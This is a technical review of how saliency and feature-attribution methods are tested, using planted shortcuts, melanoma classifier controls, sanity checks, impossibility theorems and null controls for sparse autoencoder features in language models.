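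The networks were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts whose labels followed the planted rule. Networks trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label. The researchers chose the words at random for each text, which amounts to an intervention.

Precision is the share of a method's top-ranked words that belong to the shortcut. It is computed on the top word for the first rule and the top two words for the others. The table shows precision on single-sentence film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, a network that reads words in sequence.

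| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: order | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
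| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The sentences average about 20 words, so random rankings would score roughly 0.05 for one word and 0.10 for two. Every method beats chance, but the best one depends on the network and the rule. Gradient times input always finds a single word in an LSTM but misses it about 70% of the time in BERT. On longer reviews, its precision in the LSTM fell from 1.00 for one word to 0.35 for a word in context. Each result comes from a single training run.

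The first two rows differ only in how they turn a word's gradient into one score. The gradient has one slope for each number that represents the word. If the slopes are 3 and −3, the gradient's length is √18, or about 4.2, while the average slope is 0. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used averages, found single-word shortcuts in BERT only 12% to 13% of the time.

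The choice of baseline also affected precision. In the one-word test on BERT, replacing the zero baseline of Integrated Gradients with the symbol BERT uses for hidden words raised precision from 0.29 to 0.71 on single sentences and from 0.59 to 0.99 on longer reviews. The padding symbol was slightly better on single sentences (0.79) but much worse on longer reviews (0.28). A positive control on one's own network and data can reveal a bad setting that one would miss by relying on a general recommendation.

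### Matched controls for melanoma classifiers

A watermark is easy to plant, but doctors want to know whether a method can find a medical feature. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained control classifiers to detect one feature of a skin lesion, such as irregular pigmentation. They then tested whether methods that explain classifiers in terms of such concepts could identify the feature.

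The paper's own method, the counterfactual audit, uses an image generator with a setting for each of seven features. The audit changes one setting from 0 to 1 and measures the change in the classifier's raw score. The competing method, TCAV, finds a direction in the network's internal activity that separates images with the feature from other images. It then counts how often a small step in that direction would raise the score.

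The first positive controls went wrong. The researchers trained a classifier to separate the quarter of images with the highest estimates for a bluish-white veil from the quarter with the lowest. But only 41 of 33,126 images had an estimate of 0.5 or more, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil estimate, compared with 1.22 in the estimate for blood vessels. The audit reported blood vessels and pigmentation, so it failed the control. TCAV passed, probably because its example images were chosen using the same flawed estimates.

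Rahman and colleagues then paired images that differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target feature and by at most 0.158 in any of the other six. They used four controls for each of four features.

| Method | Controls in which it found the target |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual audit | 16 of 16 |
| Regression on estimated features | 16 of 16 |
| TCAV, the researchers' version | 11 of 16 |
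| TCAV, from the Captum software library | 0 of 3 |

The regression had an easier task than it would have on real classifiers, because matching removes most of the correlation between features that would otherwise make their effects hard to separate. TCAV did poorly partly because the researchers applied it at the last layers. In two of the network types, only averaging and a linear step follow those layers, so the gradient is the same for every image and TCAV's score can only be 0 or 1. That does not explain why TCAV failed all four controls built on vision transformers.

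The audit's settings and these controls relied on feature estimates from the same network, so its errors could have affected both. The researchers repeated the test with estimates from a second network, and the audit found the target in all 12 controls. They could not test regression structures, where part of a lesion has faded, because only 37 pairs matched.

As a negative control, the researchers trained a classifier on shuffled melanoma labels. To pass, a method had to find a largest effect for this classifier that was less than a quarter of the typical largest effect for real melanoma classifiers. The audit passed with a ratio of 0.02, while the two versions of TCAV failed with 0.83 and 0.89. However, the shuffled-label classifier's raw scores barely varied, so any change in them was small. After the researchers adjusted for this, the audit's ratio was 0.47, which is also above the limit.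 The negative control therefore gives little reason to prefer the audit, whose better record comes from the positive controls.

Rahman and colleagues later trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels, for a total of 18, to find out how easily classifiers could pass the audit's test by chance. Four of the 18 met the standard for a pigmentation control, though none had learned to detect pigmentation. At that rate, at least three of four independent controls would pass about 4% of the time. The real controls for a feature share training pairs, so they are not independent and the true figure could be higher. A stricter measure, which compared the target's effect with the largest effect of any other feature, separated nearly all the controls from the shuffled-label classifiers, except those for regression structures.

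Even a good control of this kind has a known training target but, in the researchers' words, "not a known mechanism". A classifier trained to predict pigmentation may instead use something that usually accompanies it.

### Known edits and SHAP

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, changed a network's input in a known way without changing the network. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features on GPT-2 Small, a language model. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and applied SHAP to that classifier.

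They then made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits: deleting the only emotional word in a sentence, and adding a short clause such as "it was wonderful". As a check, they measured whether each edit shifted the language model's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word in the expected direction. This happened in 77% of deletions and 70% of insertions, so the edits did not always work as planted signals.

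Xie and Al-Moubayed scored SHAP by the probability that it ranked a feature whose activity had changed above one whose activity had not, so guessing would give 0.5. SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for deletions. The classifier's weights alone scored 0.61 for insertions and 0.50 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deletions are harder to detect because they spread small changes over many features. The result resembles Zhou and colleagues' finding that maps detect a watermark's presence better than its absence.

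A low score here doesn't necessarily mean SHAP is wrong. A feature can change without affecting the classifier, and its attribution should then be zero. The same problem affects the broader test, which compared attributions with the effect of altering each feature on the language model. SHAP was exact for the linear classifier, yet its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the effects and −0.05 with their direction. The classifier and the language model must therefore have depended on the features differently.

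For a non-linear classifier, attributions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of gradient times input had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, but at most 0.28 with the measured effects. Agreement between methods is therefore a poor substitute for a positive control.

### From strong signals to weak ones

Planted signals are usually strong, because the network has to learn them reliably, but people most need help finding faint shortcuts that nobody noticed in the data. Zhou and colleagues tested how visibility affects the maps by training networks in groups of five, with the same alteration at five strengths. They had scrambled the labels, so the networks needed even the faintest alteration. SHAP gave watermarks more importance as they became larger, and no other combination of method and alteration showed a consistent trend. Testing SHAP only on a large watermark would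 therefore have overstated how well it finds a small one.

The other studies also found that success did not carry over to harder cases. The maps that marked a hospital tag did poorly with blur, and methods that found a single planted word often missed one word of a planted pair. Still, a method that misses a large watermark is unlikely to find a subtle one of the same kind.

Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 20% chance that a classifier relies on a shortcut, and that maps raise a false alarm 5% of the time. If maps reveal a shortcut of this strength 95% of the time, a clean map, with nothing suspicious in it, lowers the probability of a shortcut to 0.01/0.77, or about 1%. If they reveal it only 10% of the time, the probability falls only to 0.18/0.94, or about 19%. A tester who has planted only strong signals knows the detection rate for strong shortcuts but may need the rate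 for weaker ones.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run", in which developers try their chosen methods on networks that must use a known feature before analysing the real network. Planting the feature at several strengths would show at what strength the methods begin to miss it. Developers can plant only shortcuts they have thought of, but one team can plant signals and ask another to find them without a hint, like the groups in the 2022 user study that received no warning.

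## Why a method can pass and still misreport what the model uses

A method that finds a planted watermark can still fail other controls. The table compares four methods on three tests: the parameter randomization test of Adebayo and colleagues, the disconnected images of Rao and colleagues, and the patches that Khakzar and colleagues optimized to have no effect on the class being explained. Lower scores are better in the last column.

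| Method | Randomized weights | Disconnected images | Optimized null patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Passes | Near perfect | 0.835 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Fails | Near perfect | 0.704 |
| Grad-CAM | Passes | Highlights a disconnected image of the same class | 0.135 |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on the similarity score | Near perfect | 0.534 |

None of the four methods does well on every test, but the results don't contradict one another, because each test checks something different. Randomizing the weights shows whether a map depends on what the network has learned, and Guided Backpropagation's maps mostly don't. Disconnecting an image in the grid from the output shows only whether a method assigns importance to pixels that can't affect the output. Grad-CAM does, because it averages the gradient over the whole grid.

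It is harder for a saliency map to leave the optimized patch dark, because the patch is connected to the output and strongly activates another class. Grad-CAM mostly leaves it dark, but the gradient does not. The gradient may be right to highlight a patch if its parts have effects that cancel out.

A useless method could pass both of the first two tests. For example, it could fill the connected parts of the image with random noise seeded by the network's weights and leave the disconnected parts blank. The resulting map would not show which connected pixels matter.

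A small change to a test can also change whether a method passes. Khakzar and colleagues made images with two patches, each supporting a different class, and measured how much the maps for the two classes overlapped, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical maps. Extremal Perturbation did best, with 0.039, compared with 0.176 for Grad-CAM, 0.469 for the gradient and 0.931 for FullGrad. But when the image contained only one patch, Extremal Perturbation tended to highlight that patch for both classes.

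Combining different kinds of test helps. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), which proposes a method related to Grad-CAM, adds weight randomization to its localization and removal tests because a method can score well on both while being largely independent of the model. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which tests ways of scoring descriptions of individual neurons, reaches the usual conclusion that a score is unreliable if it fails a sanity check but may still be poor if it passes. For some methods, though, there is a proof that no way of reading the scores can reliably answer certain questions about the model.

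### The same score from models that behave differently

Suppose someone wants to know whether a model's output would respond to a small change in one input, such as a pixel in a watermark. They can see only the attribution scores, and must use them to decide whether the output is flat or sloped near that input's current value.

Specificity is the probability of correctly saying "flat" when the model is flat, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly saying "sloping" when it slopes. Both refer to the worst case, meaning the model of each kind on which the person does worst. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for any attribution method that is complete and linear,

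specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the scores and guesses "sloping" 70% of the time already achieves this, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The theorem therefore means that no rule for reading the scores can guarantee better results than guessing. It holds for any two behaviours near the input, not just flat and sloping.

Completeness means that the scores sum to the model's output minus its output at the baseline, or minus its average output at the baselines if there are many. A method is linear here if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each input, it gives each input the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and the most common version of SHAP have both properties.

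The theorem needs two assumptions. First, at least some of the baseline values must lie outside the range of changes that the person is asking about, as a black baseline does for small changes to a bright pixel. Second, the possible models must include ones that behave in either way near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. The second assumption holds for networks with ReLUs but not for linear models, whose scores do show how the output responds.

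One-input models are enough to show the idea. Let the input be t = 1 and the baseline be 0. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its score to be f(1) − f(0).

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Slope at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = t | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| f = min(2t, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| f = ∣t − 0.5∣ − 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| f = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score doesn't show whether the output is sensitive to small changes in the input. The function min(2t, 1) gets a score of 1, although its output is flat beyond t = 0.5 and small changes near t = 1 have no effect. The function |t − 0.5| − 0.5 gets a score of 0, although small changes near t = 1 do change its output. Integrated Gradients gives it 0 because the slope is −1 on the first half of the path from the baseline and 1 on the second half, so the two halves cancel.

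To see why the inequality holds, suppose the person says "sloping" with probability h after seeing a score of 0. One flat model has that score, so specificity is at most 1 − h, and one sloping model also has it, so sensitivity is at most h. Their sum is therefore at most 1. In the general proof, Bilodeau and colleagues fix the model's behaviour near the input, then tilt the function farther from the input to give the score any value they want. Linearity lets them do the same in models with many inputs.

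The scores in the table are correct. A score of 0 for |t − 0.5| − 0.5 means that moving t from 1 to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The mistake is to infer that other changes to t also have no effect. Moving t from 1 to 0.5, for example, lowers the output by 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues find this mistake in Liu and colleagues' analysis of cancer trials, which took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the estimated benefit of treatment.

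### Why the theorem does not conflict with passing negative controls

When calculated exactly, Integrated Gradients and the common version of SHAP give zero to any input that the function never uses. This is consistent with a theorem that these methods can do no better than guessing, although the two results seem to conflict.

One possible rule is to say that the model uses the input whenever its score is not zero. This is always right for models that never use the input, so the rule's specificity is 1. But among models that do use the input, there is always one like |t − 0.5| − 0.5 that scores zero, so the worst-case sensitivity is 0 and the two still add up to 1. A nonzero score proves that the function depends on the input somewhere, but a function that scores zero may or may not depend on it.

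Negative controls such as disconnected images test only specificity. An exact version of Integrated Gradients would pass them all, but a user could still be badly wrong about an input with a low score. Positive controls test sensitivity, but only on models the tester has built, whereas the theorem covers the worst-case model in the whole class.

### Whether the bad cases are rare

The theorem concerns the least favourable model, but training might hardly ever produce functions like |t − 0.5| − 0.5. In that case, a zero score would usually be good evidence that an input does not matter. The theorem cannot rule this out, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average cases.

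They calculated how often the sign of the score disagrees with the sign of the slope for models of the form f = atⁿ − t at t = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They proved that the signs disagree at least 25% of the time for certain baselines, and the proof works for baselines that average zero. If n = 2 and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. When a = 1, the score is −0.64 and the slope is 1, so someone who lowered the input to raise the output, because the score is negative, would lower the output instead. The signs disagree whenever a is between 0.5 and about 2.8, which happens 31% of the time. Failures can therefore be common among very simple functions, but trained networks don't get their parameters from random draws like this, so these rates may not apply to them.

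Their experiments with trained networks are more relevant. They trained ten networks on each of five datasets of tables, on subjects such as wine, credit and chess, and three datasets of small images. They then moved one input at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output. This showed them whether raising or lowering the input would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. They then checked how well each method's scores predicted these results.

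SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad were sometimes much better. On images, every method performed close to guessing.

The results for tables are a strong reply to the objection because they came from ordinary trained networks. The results for images are weaker evidence about saliency maps, because a 10% change in one pixel barely affects most classifiers and people usually look at whole regions of a map, not single pixels. The questions also suit the gradient, which measures small changes, better than SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which compare the input with a baseline that may be far from it. The experiments therefore show that people should not use these two methods to predict the effect of small changes, but not that the methods are bad at measuring what they were designed to measure.

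The gradient can also mislead about small changes to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues state that it can perfectly distinguish flat models from sloping ones if the range of changes is small enough, but in their proof the range depends on the model. For any range fixed in advance, a function can be flat at the input but rise sharply within that range.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) identify the missing condition in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They consider a user who knows something about a model, such as that it is a decision tree, and has seen its prediction for one input. An explanation of that prediction is informative if it further narrows down how the model could classify other data. They proved, for tabular data, that the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision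 tree. Both become informative if the user knows that the model is simple enough, meaning a tree of limited depth for SHAP or a function with limited slopes and curvature for the gradient.

A limit on curvature helps because it stops the slope from changing suddenly. Suppose the slope at the current input is 3 and cannot change by more than 2 per unit. Half a unit below, the slope must still be at least 2, so lowering the input by half a unit must reduce the output by at least 1.25. Without the limit, the output could rise, fall or stay the same.

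The objection about rare cases is therefore reasonable for demonstrably simple models, but weaker for large networks whose complexity nobody has measured. Developers can also create unfavourable cases on purpose by building models to mislead explanation methods.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough changed inputs to find out. They show how many runs this takes for models whose steepness has a known limit. Suppose the output can change by at most as much as the input does, and a tester wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can change the output by 1%. The tester tries random values of the feature and, if the output changes, reports that the feature matters. A feature that has no effect never causes a false alarm. With n runs, the test's sensitivity (its chance of detecting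 a feature that can change the output by 1%) is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, which exceeds 90% after five runs.

The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that can change together. Ten pixels of a watermark would take an estimated 20,000 runs, and a patch of several hundred pixels is infeasible without further restrictions. But most practical questions are narrower. Someone who wants to know whether a classifier responds to the hospital's name on an X-ray can erase the name, or paste it onto other X-rays, in one run per image. This answers the question at least as directly as any saliency map could. A map is more useful when nobody has thought of the hospital's name yet, but a score of zero can also do the most harm in that situation.

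### Inputs that can stand in for each other

Redundancy is a much more ordinary reason for a used input to get no credit. Suppose a classifier diagnoses a disease if it sees either a lesion or a hospital tag, so that f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), where x₁ is 1 if the lesion is present and x₂ is 1 if the tag is. For an X-ray with both, the methods give these scores, using zero for an absent input:

| Method | Lesion | Tag |
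|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ | ½ |
| SHAP | ½ | ½ |
| Smallest region that preserves the output | 1 or 0 | 0 or 1 |

The gradient is zero because the inputs sum to 2, well above the point where the output stops rising. Occlusion gives each input a score of zero because the other input is enough on its own. A method that searches for the smallest sufficient region keeps one input and drops the other.

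Every row describes the function correctly in some sense, but several could mislead a person checking the classifier. If occlusion gives the tag no importance, the checker may conclude that the classifier ignores tags, but the classifier will still diagnose the disease in healthy patients whose X-rays carry one. A negative control wouldn't reveal this, because the problem is a missing score. An ordinary positive control wouldn't either, because it would make the tag the only useful signal in the training data, so removing the tag would change the output and occlusion would find it. The tester would have to plant two signals, each sufficient alone, and check what the method does when both are present.

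Khakzar and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They optimized two patches so that either one alone raised a class's score as much as both together. They reasoned that a good method should credit both patches equally, so they added up the importance the method assigned within each patch and calculated the correlation between the two totals across images.

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.703 |
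| Gradient | 0.310 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.243 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.212 |
| IBA | −0.223 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.571 |
| Extremal Perturbation | −0.680 |

Extremal Perturbation, the best method at ignoring a null patch, comes last because it tends to highlight only one of the two patches. Guided Backpropagation comes first, but Khakzar and colleagues warn against taking this as a success. It also highlights null patches, so it probably credits both patches here because it credits almost everything. Correlation is also a loose measure of equal credit, since a method that always gave one patch twice as much credit as the other would still have a correlation of 1.

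How to interpret one control's result can therefore depend on the result of another. When a method credits both patches, this is good evidence that it shares credit fairly only if another test has already shown that it doesn't credit unused patches.

### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Redundancy can also make rankings of features over a whole dataset unstable. If income and debt are closely correlated in a table of loans, a model can predict defaults about equally well from either. Retraining it with a different random seed may then change which one ranks higher.

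Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- It is faithful, meaning that it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution scores do.
- It is stable, meaning that it stays the same for every retrained version of the model.
- It is complete, meaning that it ranks every pair of features without ties. This is unrelated to scores that sum to the change in output.

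The proof requires only two versions of the model that order a pair of features, such as income and debt, differently. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other. Suppose it puts income above debt. If the ranking is also stable, it must do so for both versions. But one version gives debt the higher score, so the ranking is not faithful to that version.

Two versions like this are easy to find when the features play symmetrical roles in the data, because swapping the two features in any model gives an equally accurate one. Each feature is then equally likely to rank higher after retraining, so two retrained models disagree about the order half the time. Caraker and colleagues report a 48% disagreement rate on breast cancer data and unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

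The effect depends on how the model learns. In gradient boosting, each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so the model takes most of the information that the two features share from whichever one the first tree picks. A formula predicts that this feature will get 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much importance as the other, where ρ is their correlation. For ρ = 0.9 that is 5.3, but Caraker and colleagues measured ratios of only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth, so they describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. In a random forest, the trees learn independently, and the ratio approaches 1 as more trees are added.

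To solve this, they train at least 25 versions of the model, average the attribution scores, and report a tie when the average does not separate two features, rather than ranking every pair. This reduced disagreements to under 1%.

Averaging scores across trained models is useful for learning what models trained on this data tend to use, but it can mislead someone who wants to know about a particular model. Suppose a and b are identical in the data, and training produces f = 3a half the time and f = 3b the other half. At a = b = 2, the scores for (a, b) are (6, 0) for the first model and (0, 6) for the second, so the average is (3, 3). If the bank deploys f = 3a, the average gives b half the credit although the deployed model doesn't use it. A negative control on that model would count this as a false positive.

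Instability may not be a defect when the goal is to track the model. The two versions rely on different features, so a sound method should give them different scores. The impossibility result rules out treating one model's ranking as a lasting fact about income and debt.

### From rejecting nulls to checking what a method accepts

Even when a method has a low false positive rate, most of the regions it highlights can be wrong if the model uses few regions. Suppose a method highlights 5% of the regions a model doesn't use and 90% of those it does. These figures are invented, but they would count as good results on negative and positive controls. If the model uses 10% of the regions, about 67% of the highlighted regions are correct, since 0.09/(0.09 + 0.045) ≈ 0.67. If the model uses only 1% of them, about 15% of the highlighted regions are correct.

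*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) proposes reporting three separate rates for any test that accepts or rejects a claim:

| Rate | Definition | Equivalent for saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Null acceptance rate | Share of empty or false candidates that the test accepts | How often a method highlights an input known to be unused |
| Positive acceptance rate | Share of genuine candidates that the test accepts | How often it highlights an input known to be used |
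| Consequence agreement rate | Share of accepted candidates that an independent test supports | How often removing a highlighted region of an ordinary image changes the output more than removing a matched control |

The paper's clearest example of a high null acceptance rate comes from physics. A simplified description of a physical system is supposed to predict its own future. A description that turns every state into zero does this perfectly, because zero always stays zero, and it passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. Like a blank saliency map on a negative control, it passed because it had no content that could be wrong. It failed every time when it also had to preserve some chosen measurements of the system.

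Another experiment had the opposite result. The test rejected every null, but much of what it accepted lacked further support. This experiment tested features that sparse autoencoders had found in Pythia language models, rather than regions of saliency maps. The test linked each feature to the word, or piece of a word, that most distinctively came next when the feature was active. It accepted the link if that word was more than four times as common in that position as in the text overall, a ratio the paper calls enrichment.

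All 16 nulls failed the test. They included random directions in the model's activity, scrambled features, noisy copies of features, and features that were rarely active. But these nulls were easy to reject, since none had an enrichment above 1.2, while the features used to make the noisy copies had values of 137 to 187. The paper concedes that this set of nulls "tests little". With only 16 nulls, even independent results would be compatible with the test accepting up to 17% of such nulls.

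The researchers then checked the accepted features by ablation, which here means subtracting a feature's contribution from the model's activity. If a feature helps the model predict a word, removing it should harm predictions of that word more than those of other words. This happened for 45% of the 405 features they could test, ranging from 24% to 58% across the four combinations of model and layer. Only 0.5% of matched controls passed the same test. These were features that were active about as often and as strongly but were linked to other words.

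The comparison with the controls shows that enrichment is informative about what a feature does. But passing every null test was a poor guide to how often the accepted links would hold up, as the 45% figure shows.

The other 55% of the links could still be real, because ablation can miss real effects. Positive controls tested for this by removing a direction in the model's activity that should directly affect the word in question. In two of the four combinations, removing it often harmed other words more than that one, so the control did not work. In the other two, ablation detected 90% of the control directions and supported 40% of the enriched features. The control directions were chosen for their effect on the word, so weaker real effects could be harder to detect.

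The result changed again when the researchers added features where they were normally inactive, with support for 65% of the features. Counting either kind of evidence raised the figure to 70%, although the researchers ran no matched controls for the additions. Some features that failed under ablation may be redundant. If several features help predict the same word, removing one may hardly change the prediction, just as erasing the hospital tag changes nothing while the lesion is still there.
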